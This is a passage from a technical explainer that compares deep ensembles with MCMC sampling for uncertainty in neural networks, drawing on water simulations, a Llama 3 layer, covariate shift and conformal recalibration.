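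Thaler and colleagues then simulated water with each network and measured the angles between neighbouring molecules. At the training temperature of 298 K, the deep ensemble's band of two standard deviations covered the reference values, whereas the SGLD bands were too narrow, mainly because their average was farther off. At 260 K, outside the training conditions, the multiple SGLD runs gave accurate bands and the deep ensemble gave slightly better ones, while the single run was again highly overconfident.

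This is good evidence for separate starts but doesn't support adding a sampler to them. However, it comes from one family of samplers in a setting where tuning was difficult. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports a better result for sampling. Ten runs of a preconditioned SGHMC gave the best predictive uncertainty in its benchmark and added only 25% to the computation for training a deep ensemble. But each run took 25,000 sampling steps and kept one network every 250 steps, so each prediction averages 1,000 networks instead of ten.

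### Ten versions of one Llama 3 layer

The largest model in this debate is Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) kept most of its weights fixed and sampled the 218 million in its last attention layer. They ran SGHMC ten times, each for 20 passes through a collection of science textbooks, and kept the final weights of each run.

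In the test, the model had to predict the missing last word of 100 scientific statements in English and the same statements in Samoan. An uncertainty measure should be higher for the Samoan versions, since the textbooks contained no Samoan.

| | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | One SGHMC run | Ten SGHMC runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, total entropy | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, mutual information | – | – | 0.17 | 0.95 |
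| Loss on English | 4.68 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.40 |
| Loss on Samoan | 11.41 | 9.87 | 9.98 | 9.83 |

With ten runs, mutual information separated the languages best. With several networks from one run, it did worse than chance, since it was higher for English 83% of the time. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the single run stayed near one solution, so its networks were too similar. Networks with similar errors can agree closely on an input that all of them model poorly.

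Sommer and Rügamer cite this experiment as evidence of sampling's advantage, comparing the ensemble's score of 0.95 with 0.80 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the 0.95 is based on mutual information, which a single network doesn't have, while the 0.80 is based on total entropy. On total entropy, the ensemble scores 0.90. With 100 statements per language, each of the ensemble's scores has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference between its 0.90 and 0.95 is suggestive but not large. The ensemble's loss on English was also slightly higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

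The experiment does not compare the method with a deep ensemble. Mutual information could also be computed from ten ordinary fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, and it might detect Samoan just as well. Duffield and colleagues point out that with a large dataset, the noise that distinguishes their method from a deep ensemble becomes very small. The noise may still matter, because their predictions on film reviews got worse as they lowered the temperature towards zero, where the method becomes an ordinary deep ensemble.

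Samoan is also an easy case, since a simple language detector could flag it. A more useful test would be whether mutual information can identify the English statements that the model completes wrongly.

### Pixels that were always black

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found that Bayesian averaging with accurate sampling can be less accurate than a single conventionally trained network when new inputs differ from the training data, which is where its proponents often expect it to help most. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Averaging over HMC samples beat a single conventionally trained ResNet-20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but on heavily pixelated ones the HMC average was 44% accurate and the single network 69%.

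The simplest example of the cause is in MNIST, where the corner pixels are black in every training picture. A hidden unit in the first layer receives

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

If pixel $k$ is zero in every training image, $w_k$ never affects a prediction on the training data. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on $w_k$, and if the prior on $w_k$ is independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. A sampler correctly gives $w_k$ random values, whereas conventional training with a penalty on squared weights drives it to zero.

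The difference shows only when the corner pixels are nonzero. Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.2. These pixels then add a random number with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the input of every hidden unit. Averaging over many networks does not remove the error, because the units are nonlinear. A ReLU unit whose input should be 0 outputs 0.40 on average when its input has random errors of this size.

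Black pixels are a special case of what happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, because the posterior then equals the prior in the corresponding direction of the first-layer weights. In convolutional networks, this condition applies to small patches of the picture. Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST pictures. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training pictures varied least hurt the HMC average but hardly affected the conventionally trained network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training pictures varied most.

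Deep ensembles largely avoid this problem because each member is a conventionally trained network. The main reason is the penalty on squared weights, which pulls undetermined weights towards zero. Without it, they would stay at their random starting values. Simmering has no such penalty, and its thermostat keeps undetermined weights moving.

Some of the damage is repairable. Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer,

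$$P(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal N(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. In a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior now allows the weights only the tiny variance $\epsilon$. This made the HMC average competitive with deep ensembles on several shifts, but on CIFAR-10 pictures with altered contrast it was still worse than a single network.

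Later work supports the diagnosis. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) trained a sampler whose predictions on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images were close to those of HMC. On corrupted images, deep ensembles beat the sampler at every intensity of corruption, and at high intensities the sampler was the least accurate method tested. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) goes further than changing the first layer and lets the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. The posterior then changes with each test input, so a fixed list of sampled networks cannot represent it exactly. The paper uses a variational approximation instead.

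A defender of Bayesian averaging could correctly reply that the uncertainty about those weights is justified given the prior. Lower accuracy would also matter less if the stated confidence fell with it, and measuring coverage would show whether it does.

### Coverage where there are no data

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured coverage on noisy artificial data from the curve $x^2\sin(10x)$. They compared NUTS with a variational method that treats the weights as independent Gaussians, using networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units. NUTS usually gave the more accurate curve, but its intervals for the curve were too narrow. When they trained on the middle of the range and tested on the ends, the coverage of NUTS fell to almost zero. The variational method with ReLU units had better coverage, although such methods have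 a reputation for underestimating uncertainty.

Sheinkman and Wade suggest that the sampler explored the posterior poorly, but the model may also be part of the problem. Their prior for the noise is half of a bell curve with a scale of 0.001, while the true noise is 0.25, if both numbers are standard deviations, as the formulas for the weights imply. Even if the network matched the true curve exactly, the most probable noise level after 500 measurements would be about 0.07. The width of the posterior is roughly proportional to the assumed noise, so the intervals for the curve would be less than a third as wide as they should be. Both methods used this prior, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But it makes the experiment weak evidence against sampling in general, because a more accurate sampler would reflect the wrong prior more closely.

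A careful coverage test must also repeat the training, since a single ensemble can do well by chance. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) trains each ensemble many times from different random starts, forms intervals of many widths, and compares the share that contain the true value with the share that theory predicts. The theory assumes that the model can represent the truth.

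### Errors that all the networks share

The most serious limit on what disagreement between predictions can reveal is the assumption that the model can represent the true function. Suppose someone fits straight lines to 10,000 measurements of $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1, with noise of 0.1. The best line is $y = x - 1/6$, and every line in the posterior lies close to it. At $x = 2$ their predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.005 around 1.83, but the true value is 4. More data would reduce the standard deviation, but the predictions would still be centered near 1.83.

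For their water simulations, Thaler and colleagues trained two deep ensembles using only data from 298 K. The first ensemble's networks received the temperature as an input, and the second's did not. At other temperatures, the first ensemble's predictions of water's density spread out, and its uncertainty band included the reference values. The second ensemble's band hardly widened, and its predictions were overconfident, because its networks could not represent a force that changes with temperature.

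Like the black pixels, the temperature was constant during training, so the data could not determine the weights attached to it. Undetermined weights ruined the predictions for corrupted digits, but for water they made the networks' predictions differ exactly where there was no training data.

The choice of loss can also bias every network in an ensemble. Thaler and colleagues next simulated alanine dipeptide, a small molecule whose shape depends mainly on two angles. No ensemble's uncertainty band was wide enough to include the reference distribution of these angles. The same kind of network can match that distribution when trained on the same data with a loss that compares the simulated distributions instead of the individual forces. But under the posterior for the forces, this better network had a density $e^{-25{,}872}$ times that of a sampled one, so no sampler of that posterior would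 ever find it. Ten times as much data of the same kind did not significantly reduce the ensembles' error.

Disagreement between predictions also can't show a solution that no run visited, which is why the predictions from the single runs above varied so little. The spread also depends partly on the tuned temperature, and it doesn't show by how much. The water networks used a posterior temperature of 0.01, at which weights near a quadratic minimum spread a tenth as far as in the Bayesian posterior. Thaler and colleagues reasonably argue for cooling because one snapshot of many interacting particles may carry more information than the likelihood accounts for. But the spread of predictions then reflects that judgement as well as the data.

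### Correcting the width on held-out data

A practical response is to measure the prediction errors and adjust the uncertainty estimates to match. *BLIPs* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for modeling forces between atoms, describes deep ensembles as among the most effective methods in that field but says they often need recalibration after training.

The simplest recalibration for regression multiplies every predicted standard deviation by one factor $c$. With $m$ held-out examples,

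$$c^2 = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{(y_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

For the curves with a spread of 0.03 and noise of 0.1, $c$ is about 3.5, and the 95% band then contains about 95% of new measurements. Multiplying by $c$ corrects the average width of the band, but not necessarily its width at each input. Where the curves spread by only 0.01, the scaled spread would be 0.035, although new measurements still vary by 0.1. The right correction would have been to add the noise variance to the variance of the curves.

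Conformal prediction is more robust. For a 90% interval, the user computes the absolute errors on 99 held-out examples, takes the 90th smallest, and extends the interval by that amount on either side of each new prediction. If the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval contains the answer at least 90% of the time. This reasoning assumes nothing about the network, so it holds even if the likelihood is wrong, the temperature was tuned or the sampler never left its starting region.

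However, the guarantee holds only if the held-out examples are like the new ones, so calibrating on clean pictures doesn't guarantee coverage on pixelated ones. The 90% is also an average over inputs. If 95% of inputs are familiar and have 94.5% coverage, the other 5% can have only 5% coverage and the average will still be 90%. Conformal prediction also gives an interval rather than a whole distribution, so *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* treats coverage and interval width as the proper measures for it.

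Recalibration also uses up data, since a 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out examples. With the 36 test points of the noisy sine, the interval's half-width would be the largest of the 36 errors, a very noisy estimate. Recalibration is therefore hardest on small datasets, which is where proponents expect simmering to help most.

A single network with conformal intervals already has the right average coverage. An ensemble can improve on this if its networks disagree most where the errors are largest. The user can then divide each held-out error by the ensemble's spread before ranking the errors, which makes the intervals narrow for easy inputs and wide for hard ones. Farris and colleagues define a direct test of this, the share of the most uncertain quarter of predictions that are also in the least accurate quarter, which would be about 25% if the spread were uninformative.
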